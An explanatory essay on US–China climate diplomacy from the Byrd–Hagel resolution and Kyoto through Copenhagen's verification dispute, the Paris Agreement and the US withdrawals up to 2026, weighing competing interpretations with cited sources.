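President Bush explained his opposition to Kyoto in a letter of 13 March 2001 to Hagel and three other Republican sponsors of the resolution (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). He objected that the protocol exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. These objections match the Senate's two conditions. He also cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the treaty was unfair and ineffective.

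Most of the letter, however, is about limiting CO2 from American power stations, which Bush had promised to do as a candidate. He now wrote that he opposed such limits because they would push generators from coal to gas and raise electricity prices at a time when California was short of power. He also mentioned the incomplete state of climate science in this part of the letter, not in the paragraph on Kyoto.

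In this part of the letter, Bush wrote about coal, consumers and the western states, and did not mention foreign competitors. Fear of foreign competition may still have played some part, because expensive electricity hurts exporters. But the limit he rejected required no treaty, and Congress could have designed it to suit American industry. His refusal makes it harder to believe that China's exemption was his only serious objection.

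Two weeks later, he announced that the United States would not implement Kyoto. Other countries had not ratified it either. Coon (2001) noted in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* that only one of the countries whose ratification the protocol needed had ratified it.

### Would senators have said yes if China had?

One reading of the Byrd–Hagel vote is that the Senate would have ratified the Kyoto Protocol if developing countries such as China had accepted binding commitments, which China refused to do. Byrd's statements are the best evidence for this view. He represented a coal state but told the Senate that he believed in human-caused warming and was "not out to kill the treaty". He would have let developing countries start with modest commitments suited to their level of development, so long as these were binding and began in the same period as those of developed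 countries. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, another Democratic sponsor, said that she supported the resolution only because of jobs and would accept a treaty that also bound countries such as China.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger offer a different reading in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), based on archives and interviews. They argue that the leading opponents would have rejected any limits, with or without China. Supporters of climate action could not defeat the resolution, so they voted for it to make it meaningless.

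Much in the debate supports this view. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would oppose the treaty whatever happened to the resolution. Jon Kyl of Arizona thought the United States should not accept binding limits under any circumstances. Of the 13 Republicans who spoke or submitted statements, ten called the science uncertain or unsettled, an objection that a Chinese signature would not have answered. In October, Hagel (1997) listed five objections to the treaty in *Global Warming*: weak science, the exemption of developing countries, economic damage, lost sovereignty and harm to national security. Binding China would have removed the objection about developing countries and eased the one about economic damage.

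Supporters tried to soften the text. In response to prepared questions from Kerry, Chafee and Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, Byrd said on the record that the resolution did not demand identical commitments and left room for emissions trading. Kerry then dropped an amendment he had ready. Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut even argued that the resolution was compatible with the Berlin Mandate.

The second reading explains the unanimous vote much better than the first. Otherwise, it is hard to see why Inhofe and Barbara Boxer, a committed environmentalist from California, would have voted the same way. But it does not explain Byrd, or why 20 Democrats sponsored the resolution when they could have just voted for it at the end. The softening also did not fully succeed. When Kerry said that nothing in the text was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate, Byrd contradicted him, and Kerry corrected himself.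 The interviews were also conducted years later, and people who regret a vote have a reason to remember it as a tactic. If opponents used China as a pretext, they chose it because other senators, and the unions behind them, really were worried about losing jobs to other countries.

The resolution's wording weakens the first reading. Its two conditions are separated by "or", so a treaty that bound China could still have failed on cost. Official cost estimates ranged from $13 billion to $397 billion, so any senator who wanted to vote no could have found a respectable reason.

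Both readings can be true of different senators, and the two-thirds rule gives committed opponents more weight because 34 votes can block a treaty. The resolution had 45 Republican sponsors. Binding China would probably have won over Byrd and some Democrats from industrial states, but it is much less likely that this would have produced the 67 votes needed for approval. The Senate never had to decide, because China and the other large developing countries refused binding limits.

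## Why did China and other developing countries refuse binding limits?

The governments that the Senate wanted to bind thought the 1992 climate convention had settled the matter. In Article 3.1 (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*), all countries agreed to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. CBDR takes its name from this clause.

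The wording gives two grounds for treating countries differently: who caused the problem and who can afford to solve it. The negotiators did not say how to measure either one, or what should happen when a poor country grows rich.

In practice, a country counted as developing if it was not listed in Annex I. *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey, 1996), written for the US Congress, reproduces the list, which named 35 countries and the European Economic Community. It covered the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and former communist countries in Europe. Turkey was on the list as an OECD member, while Kuwait, which was much richer, was not. A country could be added only with its own consent, and few had any reason to agree. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed out of Annex I.

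### How the Berlin Mandate closed the question

The first conference under the convention met in Berlin in March 1995 to decide what should follow the existing commitments, which ran only to 2000. Germany had suggested limiting the growth of emissions in "certain more advanced developing countries". These included China, India and Brazil, according to *Despite Third World pressures, the Northern countries refused self-restraint*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. *Hedging on commitments* (India Environment Portal, 1997) reports that the United States and Australia took up the idea, arguing that growth in India and China would cancel out any cuts by rich countries.

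The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) records that China would not accept new categories of countries and that the African states refused any new commitments. Even the small island states, which feared rising seas most, proposed that developed countries cut their CO2 to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005 and that developing countries take on no further commitments.

After Germany dropped its suggestion, India led 72 developing countries, without the oil exporters, in proposing terms for the talks. On the last night, the rich and developing countries sat in separate rooms. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, went back and forth between them until they agreed at six in the morning.

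Under the Berlin Mandate, governments would negotiate targets for Annex I countries and "not introduce any new commitments" for the rest. The mandate justified this by noting that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their needs. Governments had therefore foreseen, and accepted in writing, the rise in China's emissions that critics later treated as an oversight in Kyoto. When the Senate demanded commitments from developing countries in 1997, the Kyoto negotiators had already been working for two years under instructions that ruled out new ones.

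### Why should the rich go first?

In *After You* (1994), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that it is wrong for rich countries to refuse to cut their emissions until poor countries do the same. He reasoned that the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas without warming, so a country that takes more than its fair share leaves less for others. This wrongs them even if no treaty has yet defined the shares. Shue thought a country should stop wronging others without asking for anything in return, and he called a threat to continue "simple bullying".

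Shue thought the gap in emissions per person between industrialised and developing countries was unfair by any plausible standard, so this argument does not require an exact definition of a fair share. He cited estimates that the industrialised countries, excluding the former Soviet bloc, had 16% of the world's people and emitted 49% of its carbon, while China had 24% of the people and emitted 10%. The average person in the industrialised countries emitted about ten times as much as the average person in the developing countries.

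Shue also answered the complaint that acting alone is pointless. He thought climate policy was less like an arch, which collapses if one stone is missing, than like a wall, which may do some good even if it is unfinished. In terms of the games above, he was denying that climate change is a stag hunt.

The argument supports early cuts by rich countries much better than it supports a lasting exemption for everyone else. Shue expected poor countries to keep their emissions per person far below the levels rich countries had reached, which he called an unprecedented sacrifice.

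Shue had earlier distinguished subsistence emissions, which people cannot avoid in meeting their basic needs, from luxury emissions. A villager's cooking fire and a tourist's flight may release the same amount of CO2, but giving up the fire would harm the villager far more than giving up the flight would harm the tourist. Shue was objecting to plans to cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. Brazil's delegation raised a similar worry in Berlin. It opposed letting rich countries earn credit for projects in poor ones and said it did not want to exchange "smoke for trees".

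Cheap clean energy weakens this argument, because a family that can afford solar power no longer needs a right to burn coal. Shue accepted in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that carbon-free energy can now be made as affordable as fossil fuel, though he still saw tensions between development and climate policy.

### A formula for development rights

Baer, Athanasiou, Kartha and colleagues (2008), in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, turned these arguments into a way of dividing the world's climate bill. They set a threshold of $7,500 of income per person per year, adjusted for differences in prices and 25% above their estimate of a global poverty line. People below the threshold owe nothing. The rest of the calculation has three parts:

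- **Capacity** is the sum of everyone's income above $7,500. Someone who earns $10,000 adds $2,500 to the country's capacity, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing.
- **Responsibility** is the country's emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold.
- **Obligation** is the average of the country's share of world capacity and its share of world responsibility.

For 2010, the United States had 29.7% of the capacity and 36.4% of the responsibility, so its share of the bill was 33.1%, compared with 5.5% for China and 0.5% for India. Because incomes were expected to grow, the American share was projected to fall to 25.5% by 2030 and the Chinese share to rise to 15.2%.

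Unlike Annex I, the formula adjusts automatically as countries develop. It also gives China and India some obligation from the start, because Baer and colleagues wanted to exempt poor people rather than poor countries. They pointed to Mukesh Ambani, an Indian billionaire who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai, and argued that the rich in developing countries should not be able to "hide behind the poor".

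The results depend heavily on choices that governments would have to negotiate. A start date of 1990 leaves out most of the coal that Britain and America burned to industrialise, while a higher threshold would reduce China's obligation. Even so, the proposal shows that a government could take the development argument seriously and still reject a complete exemption for China.

### What was wrong with a permanent exemption?

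The most common objection to Annex I is that the list stayed almost the same while the world economy changed. As early as 1996, Morrissey noted complaints that developing countries had no way to move into Annex I as their economies grew. China's economy grew more than tenfold between 1992 and the 2020s, but its status under the convention stayed the same.

Another objection is that negotiators can limit only future emissions, and developing countries will produce most of those, so an exemption that made sense for a decade could not last much longer. Baer and colleagues calculated that, for a good chance of staying below 2°C, emissions in developing countries would have to peak before 2020 and then fall by nearly 6% a year, even if Annex I countries cut theirs to 90% below the 1990 level by 2050.

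Exemptions can also encourage factories to move, as American senators feared. The exempt countries then acquire industries that will lobby against future limits.

These objections show that a list of countries was a poor way to apply the claim that rich countries owe more because of their past emissions, but they don't rebut the claim itself.

### One carbon budget, three ways to share it

The principle used to divide emissions between countries can matter more than the size of the cut. Suppose governments agree that the world may emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and industry. The table divides this budget between countries under three rules, using the 2024 emissions and population figures given earlier and a world population of about 8.16 billion.

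| Rule | United States, billion tonnes | China, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to current emissions | 120 | 330 |
| Equal amounts per person from now on | 42 | 173 |
| Equal amounts per person, counting past emissions | −315 | 214 |

The third rule adds the roughly 1,800 billion tonnes that the world has already emitted to the 1,000 billion still allowed. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so its share of the 2,800 billion is 117 billion tonnes. It has already emitted about 432 billion, which is 315 billion more than its share. It could make up for the excess only by buying allowances from other countries or by removing CO2 from the air.

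China gets the most under the first rule, which gives larger allowances to countries that pollute heavily today. At its current rate of about 13 billion tonnes a year, China would use up its allowance in about 25 years under that rule, 13 under the second and 16 under the third.

In 2000, a division by current emissions would have given China 140 billion tonnes, and equal rights per person would have given it about 205 billion. Equal rights would now cut China's allowance by almost half compared with a division by current emissions. India, which emits only about 2 tonnes per person, would still gain from equal rights.

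The third rule still places heavy responsibility on the United States, but it blames living Americans for coal that their great-grandparents burned without knowing the harm. It also measures two centuries of emissions against today's population. Starting the count in 1990 would avoid blaming people for their ancestors' emissions, and it would greatly reduce American responsibility.

Kyoto's targets were closest to the first rule. Negotiators set them as percentages of each country's 1990 emissions, so a country that had polluted heavily kept a large allowance. China had good reason in 1997 to fear that such a target would lock in its low emissions per person.

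### From "applicable to all" to "national circumstances"

Governments began to dismantle the fixed division in Durban in 2011, when they agreed to negotiate a new deal by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". Their decision did not mention CBDR, but the deal would be "under the Convention", so India and others could argue that the principle still applied. The deal could also apply to all Parties without giving them the same obligations.

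In their joint announcement of November 2014, the United States and China endorsed CBDR "in light of different national circumstances", and governments put almost the same phrase into Article 2 of the Paris Agreement a year later. The agreement does not use the annexes, and it requires every country to submit a pledge, though it still expects developed countries to lead. This compromise allowed American officials to say that a country's duties would now change as it grew, and Chinese officials to say that the principle had survived.

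The International Court of Justice considered the phrase in a July 2025 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The judges held that the added words leave the core of CBDR intact but mean that a country's status as developed or developing depends on its present situation. This undermines the idea that China's status in 1992 can settle its duties today. It does not help the United States much, because the judges also treated differences in historical emissions and ability to pay as legally relevant. Governments can cite the opinion, but it is not binding.

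By COP31 in November 2026, much of the argument had moved from who must cut emissions to who must pay. Developed countries had promised to mobilise at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Xinhua's *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations* (2026) reports that Bangladesh's environment minister complained that contributions were not obligatory and said the rich countries responsible should have to pay. Carbon Brief reports that governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) lists equity and historical responsibility among the issues that divided the conference.

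Developing countries were divided in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung report that a few small island states and least developed countries sided with the EU in the dispute over fossil fuels, while the Arab and African groups opposed the EU. A country's exposure to rising seas or dependence on oil may now predict its position better than how the 1992 climate convention classified it.

### Were the claims principled or strategic?

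The island states provide the best evidence that developing countries refused limits on principle. They had the most to lose from Chinese and Indian emissions, yet they proposed a treaty that left those emissions unlimited. They may have done so partly to keep the developing countries' coalition together, but their proposal is hard to explain if the fairness argument was only a cover for large emitters. The argument also had a factual basis in 1995, when China's emissions per person were still well below the world average.

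There is equally specific evidence that strategy played a part. Down To Earth, which sympathised with India, reports that India and China at first opposed a treaty to cut rich countries' emissions because they feared the talks might extend to their own. If they had cared only about making rich countries go first, they should have welcomed the treaty. China's objection to new categories also fits poorly with a principle that ties duties to capabilities, since China's capabilities were growing quickly. Baer and colleagues, who support the developing countries' case, concede that those countries' negotiators did not always argue in good faith.

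Developing countries' objections reflected both principle and self-interest, in proportions that differed between countries and changed over time. The principled case remains strong for India, but China's was much weaker by 2009 than it had been in 1995. *US-China showdown still looms over climate talks* (Heilprin and Anna, 2009) described China as the world's largest polluter. China still resisted binding cuts, citing rich countries' historical responsibility and its own level of development. Its emissions per person had by then passed the world average, so it had reason to rely on these arguments rather than on low emissions per person. They still had force, but they justified a lighter limit better than no limit.

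American policy made the exemption easier to defend. Carlarne (2010), in *The Glue That Binds or the Straw That Broke the Camel's Back*, argues that the United States took the pressure off China and India by abandoning Kyoto just as their emissions were growing fastest. Under CBDR, developed countries were supposed to cut emissions first, and the largest of them had not. If the United States had met its Kyoto target, China would have needed a new reason to refuse a limit.

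## Why did verification divide the United States and China at Copenhagen?

The senators behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution had wanted China to accept a target. By December 2009, when governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto, China had announced one but refused to make it binding. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, explained in Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV* that Congress wanted China to commit to a firm figure and accept international oversight of its progress. Once China had announced a figure, the two countries argued mainly about oversight, which negotiators call MRV (measuring, reporting and verification).

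### What each side offered

The pledges below come from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report *U.N. Climate Change Conference, Copenhagen, Denmark, December 2009* (2010) and from Feng and Buhi's *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (2010), which gives a day-by-day account of the conference.

| | Pledge for 2020 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
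| United States | Emissions 17% below 2005 | An overall deal with "robust" contributions from China and other emerging economies |
| China | 40–45% less CO2 per unit of GDP than in 2005 | None, but voluntary |
| India | 20–25% less per unit of GDP than in 2005 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Emissions 20% below 1990, or 30% | 30% only if others made comparable cuts |

Neither of the two largest emitters was impressed by the other's offer. The American offer was only about 4% below the 1990 level, according to Cao's *When China said “no”*, while China wanted rich countries to cut by 40%. China's own pledge limited emissions per unit of GDP, not total emissions. If its economy grew by 8% a year, it would be 3.2 times as large in 2020 as in 2005, and China could keep its pledge while emitting 75% to 90% more CO2. Santarius, Benecke and colleagues (2010) add in *Failure or Opportunity* that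 a 2004 energy plan already implied a cut of more than 40% in this ratio.

Denmark, the host, had given up on a treaty by the autumn. Todd Stern, then the chief American climate negotiator, recalls in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019) that the obstacle was legally binding commitments. Developing countries would not accept them, and the United States would not unless China did. The Danes therefore proposed a political agreement, with a treaty to follow.

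### What would outsiders have checked?

Governments mostly calculate their CO2 emissions by counting the coal, oil and gas their economies burn and multiplying each by its carbon content. They report the result, and verification means someone else checks the data and the method. Under Kyoto, international teams of experts reviewed rich countries' figures every year. Developing countries reported less often and in less detail, without a comparable review.

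American officials said they wanted information, not access to factories. Senator John Kerry told reporters in Copenhagen that the United States would not send inspectors and was asking for "information exchange and sharing". Alex Wang, who ran the NRDC's environmental law programme in China, said inspections would be impossible anyway. In *The President's News Conference in Copenhagen, Denmark* (2009), President Obama compared the process to the World Trade Organization's reviews of trade commitments. He said that if he claimed to have cut emissions by tightening mileage standards for cars, others could check whether the standards were in force.

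China had some reason not to rely on these assurances, because nobody had written the rules. Dialogue Earth found no clear definition of oversight from either side. Lee and Johnston (2010) complain in *The Copenhagen Challenge* that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton never defined the "transparency" she demanded.

### Why China resisted and Washington insisted

China's main stated objection was that outside verification would violate its sovereignty. It also saw no duty to accept oversight without extra aid in return. That view fits the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which rich countries were also expected to help pay for action elsewhere. China was paying for its own emissions cuts, and a review would have made its voluntary pledge look more like an obligation.

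In *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, John Lee suspects that Beijing opposed verification because foreign experts would have exposed how little control it had over local officials. He argues that these officials routinely falsified economic figures to meet their targets. His article is an opinion piece from just after the conference and offers no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders were thinking, but the statistics were indeed unreliable.

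Trade gave China another reason for caution. American climate bills included charges on imports, and American companies could have cited a missed Chinese target to demand those charges. Doniger thought openness would protect China instead, because the bills spared countries that were doing all they could.

Trade was also a large part of why Washington insisted on verification. A treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate, and even an ordinary climate bill needed 60 to overcome a filibuster. Lee and Johnston quote Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a strong supporter of limits on American emissions, who said there was a sense that the United States had been "burned" when other countries broke free trade agreements. He also thought that unverified Chinese cuts would help the bill's opponents, who warned of an exodus of jobs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff expected reviews to show where failures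 by developing countries might harm American competitiveness. These were competitiveness concerns in the narrow sense, prompted by the fear that China might promise a cut and quietly miss it.

### The last two days

On Thursday 17 December, Clinton announced that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries, from public and private sources. She said the lack of even a commitment to transparency would be "a kind of deal breaker". China did not expect any of this money, and Stern had already said that he did not envisage American public funds going there. The pressure on China came through poorer countries, which would lose the money if China refused to commit to transparency. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, later said that Obama had told the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get nothing unless China, India, Brazil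 and South Africa signed. John Lee, who blamed China for the result, called the American offer "a clever trap".

He Yafei, China's vice foreign minister, responded that China would consider voluntary "international exchanges" of information. That night the Danes gathered the leaders of about 30 countries in a last attempt to save the talks. China sent He instead of Premier Wen Jiabao, which the American and European delegations took as a snub. Chinese officials said nobody had formally invited Wen, and that he had sent his foreign minister to protest. Western reporters attributed his absence to anger about verification. Both explanations could be true, since Wen would have had little reason to overlook a missing invitation if he was already angry.

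On Friday, Wen promised the full conference more transparency and "international dialogue and cooperation", but did not offer outside verification. Obama said in *Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference* (2009) that a review "need not be intrusive", but that an agreement without one would be "empty words on a page". According to Bellona, an environmental group, White House staff and He Yafei seemed to have settled the issue before Obama spoke, though other observers disagreed.

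They had certainly not settled the wording. That evening Obama went to find Wen and, in Stern's account, walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Within about an hour, the five leaders had agreed that countries would submit their pledges to the UNFCCC instead of merely announcing them, and that developing countries would accept some form of review. Their text, the *Copenhagen accord* (2009), created three levels of checking:

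- **Rich countries' targets and aid** would be subject to international MRV.
- **Actions that developing countries paid for themselves** would be subject to domestic MRV. Governments would report the results every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected".
- **Actions supported by foreign aid** would be subject to international MRV.

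The United States could now say that outsiders would examine China's figures, and China could say that it alone verified them. The leaders left the guidelines for later talks and set no penalty for missing a pledge. They also endorsed a 2°C limit on warming and asked for pledges by 31 January 2010. They promised developing countries nearly $30 billion over 2010–2012 and the $100 billion a year by 2020.

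### Why the conference only "took note"

The Danish prime minister presented the Accord to the full conference at about three o'clock on Saturday morning and gave delegates an hour to consider it. He needed a consensus because the UNFCCC's members had never agreed on a rule for voting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that Tuvalu objected to leaders announcing a deal before the conference had seen it, and that Bolivia resented having 60 minutes to make a decision affecting millions of lives. Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also opposed the Accord.

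Most negotiating groups, including the African Union and the least developed countries, wanted to adopt the Accord. After a session of nearly 13 hours, delegates agreed that the conference would only "take note" of it. This recorded the document without approving it and let governments sign up individually. The objectors had complained mostly that a few leaders had made the deal and that it would do little for the climate, not about the compromise on verification.

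### Who was to blame?

Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, accused China of trying to "hijack" the conference. Mark Lynas, a British journalist who was advising the Maldives, wrote that a Chinese official had insisted on deleting the rich countries' promise to cut emissions by 80% by 2050. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, demanded to know why rich countries could not even mention their own targets. Lynas saw this at the larger leaders' meeting but was not present when Obama and the other four leaders made the final bargain.

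China's position is easier to understand alongside another target in the talks, halving global emissions by 2050. Cao cites a Chinese delegate, Lü Xuedu, who put global emissions in 1990 at 21 billion tonnes, so halving them would leave 10.5 billion. If rich countries had produced two-thirds of the 1990 total and then cut their emissions by 80%, they would still emit 2.8 billion tonnes. That would leave less than 8 billion for all developing countries, and China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005. Together, the two targets would have implied a tight limit on China's emissions, though neither mentioned China.

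This explains why China opposed the two targets together, but not why it also rejected the 80% target on its own. Santarius and colleagues report that China refused any long-term targets until rich countries promised deeper cuts by 2020.

Other writers blame Washington. Cao argues that American targets were too weak for a strong agreement even if China had agreed, and that the United States was content with a weak one because Congress was not ready for anything binding. Lee and Johnston think the two governments had been making private progress on MRV until Clinton's public threat embarrassed China and pushed India to China's side. They note that the final text mostly repeated terms from the 2007 Bali talks, so the quarrel may have been unnecessary. But He Yafei made his concession on the same day as Clinton's offer, which suggests the pressure also worked.

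In the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime*, the American law professor Daniel Bodansky argues that the United States and China disagreed about the basic form of a treaty. The United States wanted rich and developing countries alike to make legal commitments, even if the commitments differed. China would not accept a legal limit on its emissions, however lenient. The countries with Kyoto targets would not take on new ones unless both joined. Bodansky thinks clumsy chairing and a few obstructive countries made little difference to the outcome.

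The order of events supports Bodansky. The leaders settled the wording on verification on Friday night but still had no treaty. According to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by the American think tank C2ES, a draft circulating that evening called for "a legally binding instrument" the following year. The phrase was gone by the closing session, where India and Saudi Arabia opposed restoring it. Even perfect verification would not have resolved that dispute or governments' remaining disagreements over whether to extend Kyoto, how much aid to provide, and whether to aim for 1.5°C instead of 2°C.

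### Was Washington right to worry?

In 2015, China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figures for coal use for every year back to 2000, after an economic census revealed gaps in its data, especially from small companies and factories. It raised the 2012 figure by about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. Burning that much coal releases roughly a billion tonnes of CO2, more than Germany emits in a year.

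The size of the error shows that the American worry was reasonable. The correction for 2012 also came three years late, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive, as the repeated version of the game above shows. But the Chinese government itself found and published the error, which would be surprising if it had been hiding the coal to look good in climate talks. Outside researchers had also pointed out in 2012 that the provinces' energy figures for 2010 implied about 1.4 billion tonnes more CO2 than the national figures did. They needed only published data, which supports Kerry's view that sharing information could achieve a lot. Inspectors visiting large power stations might well have missed the small firms.

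The revision mattered less for China's Copenhagen pledge than for the world's total emissions. The pledge compared emissions per unit of GDP in 2020 with those in 2005, and the bureau raised its figures for both 2005 and later years, so some of the error cancelled out. China eventually reported a 48.4% cut by 2020. Assuming the 2005 figure was right, emissions in 2020 would have had to be about 16% higher than reported for China to miss even the 40% end of its pledge. The target was so easy to meet that checking it did not require very accurate data, whereas checking a 5% cut in total emissions would have required much better figures than China had in 2009.

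Obama told reporters that satellites could already monitor "a lot of what takes place". That was optimistic for CO2, because NASA's first satellite designed to measure the gas had crashed after launch in February 2009 and a Japanese one had been in orbit for less than a year. The measurement is also difficult because plants and oceans exchange about 20 times as much CO2 with the air each year as fossil fuels add.

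NASA launched a replacement, OCO-2, in 2014. Ray Nassar and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could estimate a large American power station's emissions on a given day to within 17% of the reported figure. But OCO-2 observes only narrow strips of the Earth and cannot see through clouds, so it cannot produce a national total by itself. Analysts can combine its readings with ground measurements, satellite images that show which plants are running, and records of coal production and trade. A government would now struggle to hide a billion tonnes of emissions a year for long, but an error of a few per cent could still go unnoticed.

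China pledged to cut its emissions per unit of GDP, and satellites cannot check GDP. If China had overstated its 2020 GDP by 10%, a reported 45% cut would have been a cut of only 39.5%, just short of the 40% minimum it had pledged. John Lee's complaint about China's growth figures was therefore relevant to the climate pledge, and better monitoring of emissions would not have resolved it.

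## How was the Paris Agreement reached, and has it held?

At Copenhagen, China would not accept a legal limit on its emissions, and the United States would not accept one unless China did. Both still held those positions in December 2015, when they and nearly every other government adopted the Paris Agreement. By then, negotiators had stopped asking for binding targets, and both governments had more reasons of their own to cut emissions.

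### Why both countries could offer more by 2014

On the worst day of Beijing's smog in January 2013, fine-particle pollution averaged roughly 20 times the World Health Organization's guideline. Much of it came from coal, which is also China's main source of CO2. That September, the government ordered the region around Beijing to cut fine particles by 25% by 2017 and capped coal's share of national energy use. China's coal use fell from 2013 to 2016, though it later climbed past its old peak.

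A country that cleans its air benefits whatever other countries do. In the two-state game above, A loses 5 by cutting emissions and gains 3 from slower warming. If cleaner air were worth another 3, A would gain by cutting even if B did nothing and there were no catastrophe to escape. Clean energy was also getting cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by about 80% between 2009 and 2015, largely because Chinese factories expanded.

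President Obama's main obstacle was the Senate, which in 2010 gave up on a climate bill that the House had passed. He turned to the Clean Air Act, which already let the Environmental Protection Agency limit pollution. In June 2014, the agency proposed the first national limits on CO2 from existing power stations, where cheap gas from fracking was already replacing coal. Obama could now promise larger emissions cuts without a new law from Congress.

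Todd Stern and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had kept meeting since Copenhagen, and in 2013 the two governments set up a joint working group on climate. Private talks let each side find out what the other could accept, without the public ultimatums of 2009. Nobody can say how much the relationship contributed, because the incentives were also improving.

### What did Obama and Xi promise?

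The two presidents announced their targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 and to try for 28%. China intended to peak its CO2 emissions around 2030 and to try to do so earlier. It also aimed to get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030.

Mitch McConnell, soon to be Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to "do nothing at all for 16 years". He was wrong about the energy target, which the White House estimated would require China to build 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the size of the American power system. His complaint was fairer about the emissions peak, because China did not say how high its emissions would peak, and some researchers already expected them to level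 off around that time.

The American and Chinese targets did not depend on each other, so the two countries were not really trading cuts. The arrangement was valuable politically because Obama could tell Americans that China had promised to stop increasing its emissions, and other developing countries could no longer point to China as a reason to promise nothing.

In September 2015, the presidents also agreed on the outline of a compromise on verification, endorsing a stronger system for reporting and review with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. Before the Paris conference began, this had settled much of the dispute that dominated the last two days at Copenhagen.

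### How the agreement works

Each country sets its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and more than 180 countries had submitted one by the end of the Paris conference. Governments therefore did not need a formula for dividing up a carbon budget or a new list of countries required to cut emissions. They addressed differentiation, the principle that countries have different responsibilities, in a carefully worded clause.

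The targets are not legally binding, but many of the procedures are. A country must submit an NDC, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its progress. A country that tries but misses its target has not broken the agreement, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. China could therefore join without a legal limit on its emissions, and the United States did not have to accept a limit that China lacked.

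Countries must submit a new NDC every five years, and each one is supposed to go further than the last. Before each round, governments take stock of their collective progress, as they first did in 2023. This process expects every country, not only those in Annex I, to increase its commitments over time, although each chooses how quickly.

Reporting follows common rules. Copenhagen had created different levels of checking for rich and developing countries, but under Paris, international experts review every country's reports. A developing country can ask for flexibility, such as reporting less often or in less detail, but under rules agreed in 2018 it must explain which requirements it cannot yet meet and when it expects to improve. The experts may not question whether it needs the flexibility. The agreement describes the process as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", which addresses China's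 old objection about sovereignty.

The agreement also avoided a Senate vote because of its form. When the Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee said that any later agreement with binding emission targets would need the Senate's consent. The Paris targets were not binding, and most of the other duties resembled those already in the UNFCCC, so Obama treated Paris as an executive agreement, which a president can join alone. Many Republicans disputed this.

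The Paris Agreement nearly failed because its final draft said that developed countries "shall" continue to lead with economy-wide targets, which American lawyers read as a legal obligation. Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept the wording. An official then read out a list of technical corrections that changed "shall" to "should", and the conference adopted the text minutes later.

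### Why has the United States left twice?

The arrangement that let Obama join without the Senate also let President Trump leave without it.

| Step | Announced | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
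| Exit from the UNFCCC | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

21st Century Chronicle, a news site, gives the effective dates of the first exit and the return. The formal dates of the later withdrawals come from official United Nations notices, *United States of America* (2025) for Paris and *United States of America* (2026) for the UNFCCC. The first exit took more than three years because a country cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and must then wait another year.

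As of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a member of the UNFCCC. The presidential memorandum that ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC covered 66 international organisations and treaties, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) describes an exit from the UNFCCC as unprecedented.

The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the withdrawal illegal, points out that the next president could rejoin the UNFCCC. Lawyers disagree about whether that would take another two-thirds vote in the Senate or whether its 1992 approval still counts. The answer also affects membership of the Paris Agreement, which is open only to UNFCCC members. Either way, other governments have reason to discount American promises. Resources' *America's great global governance withdrawal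 risks global climate action* expects the uncertainty to last for the foreseeable future.

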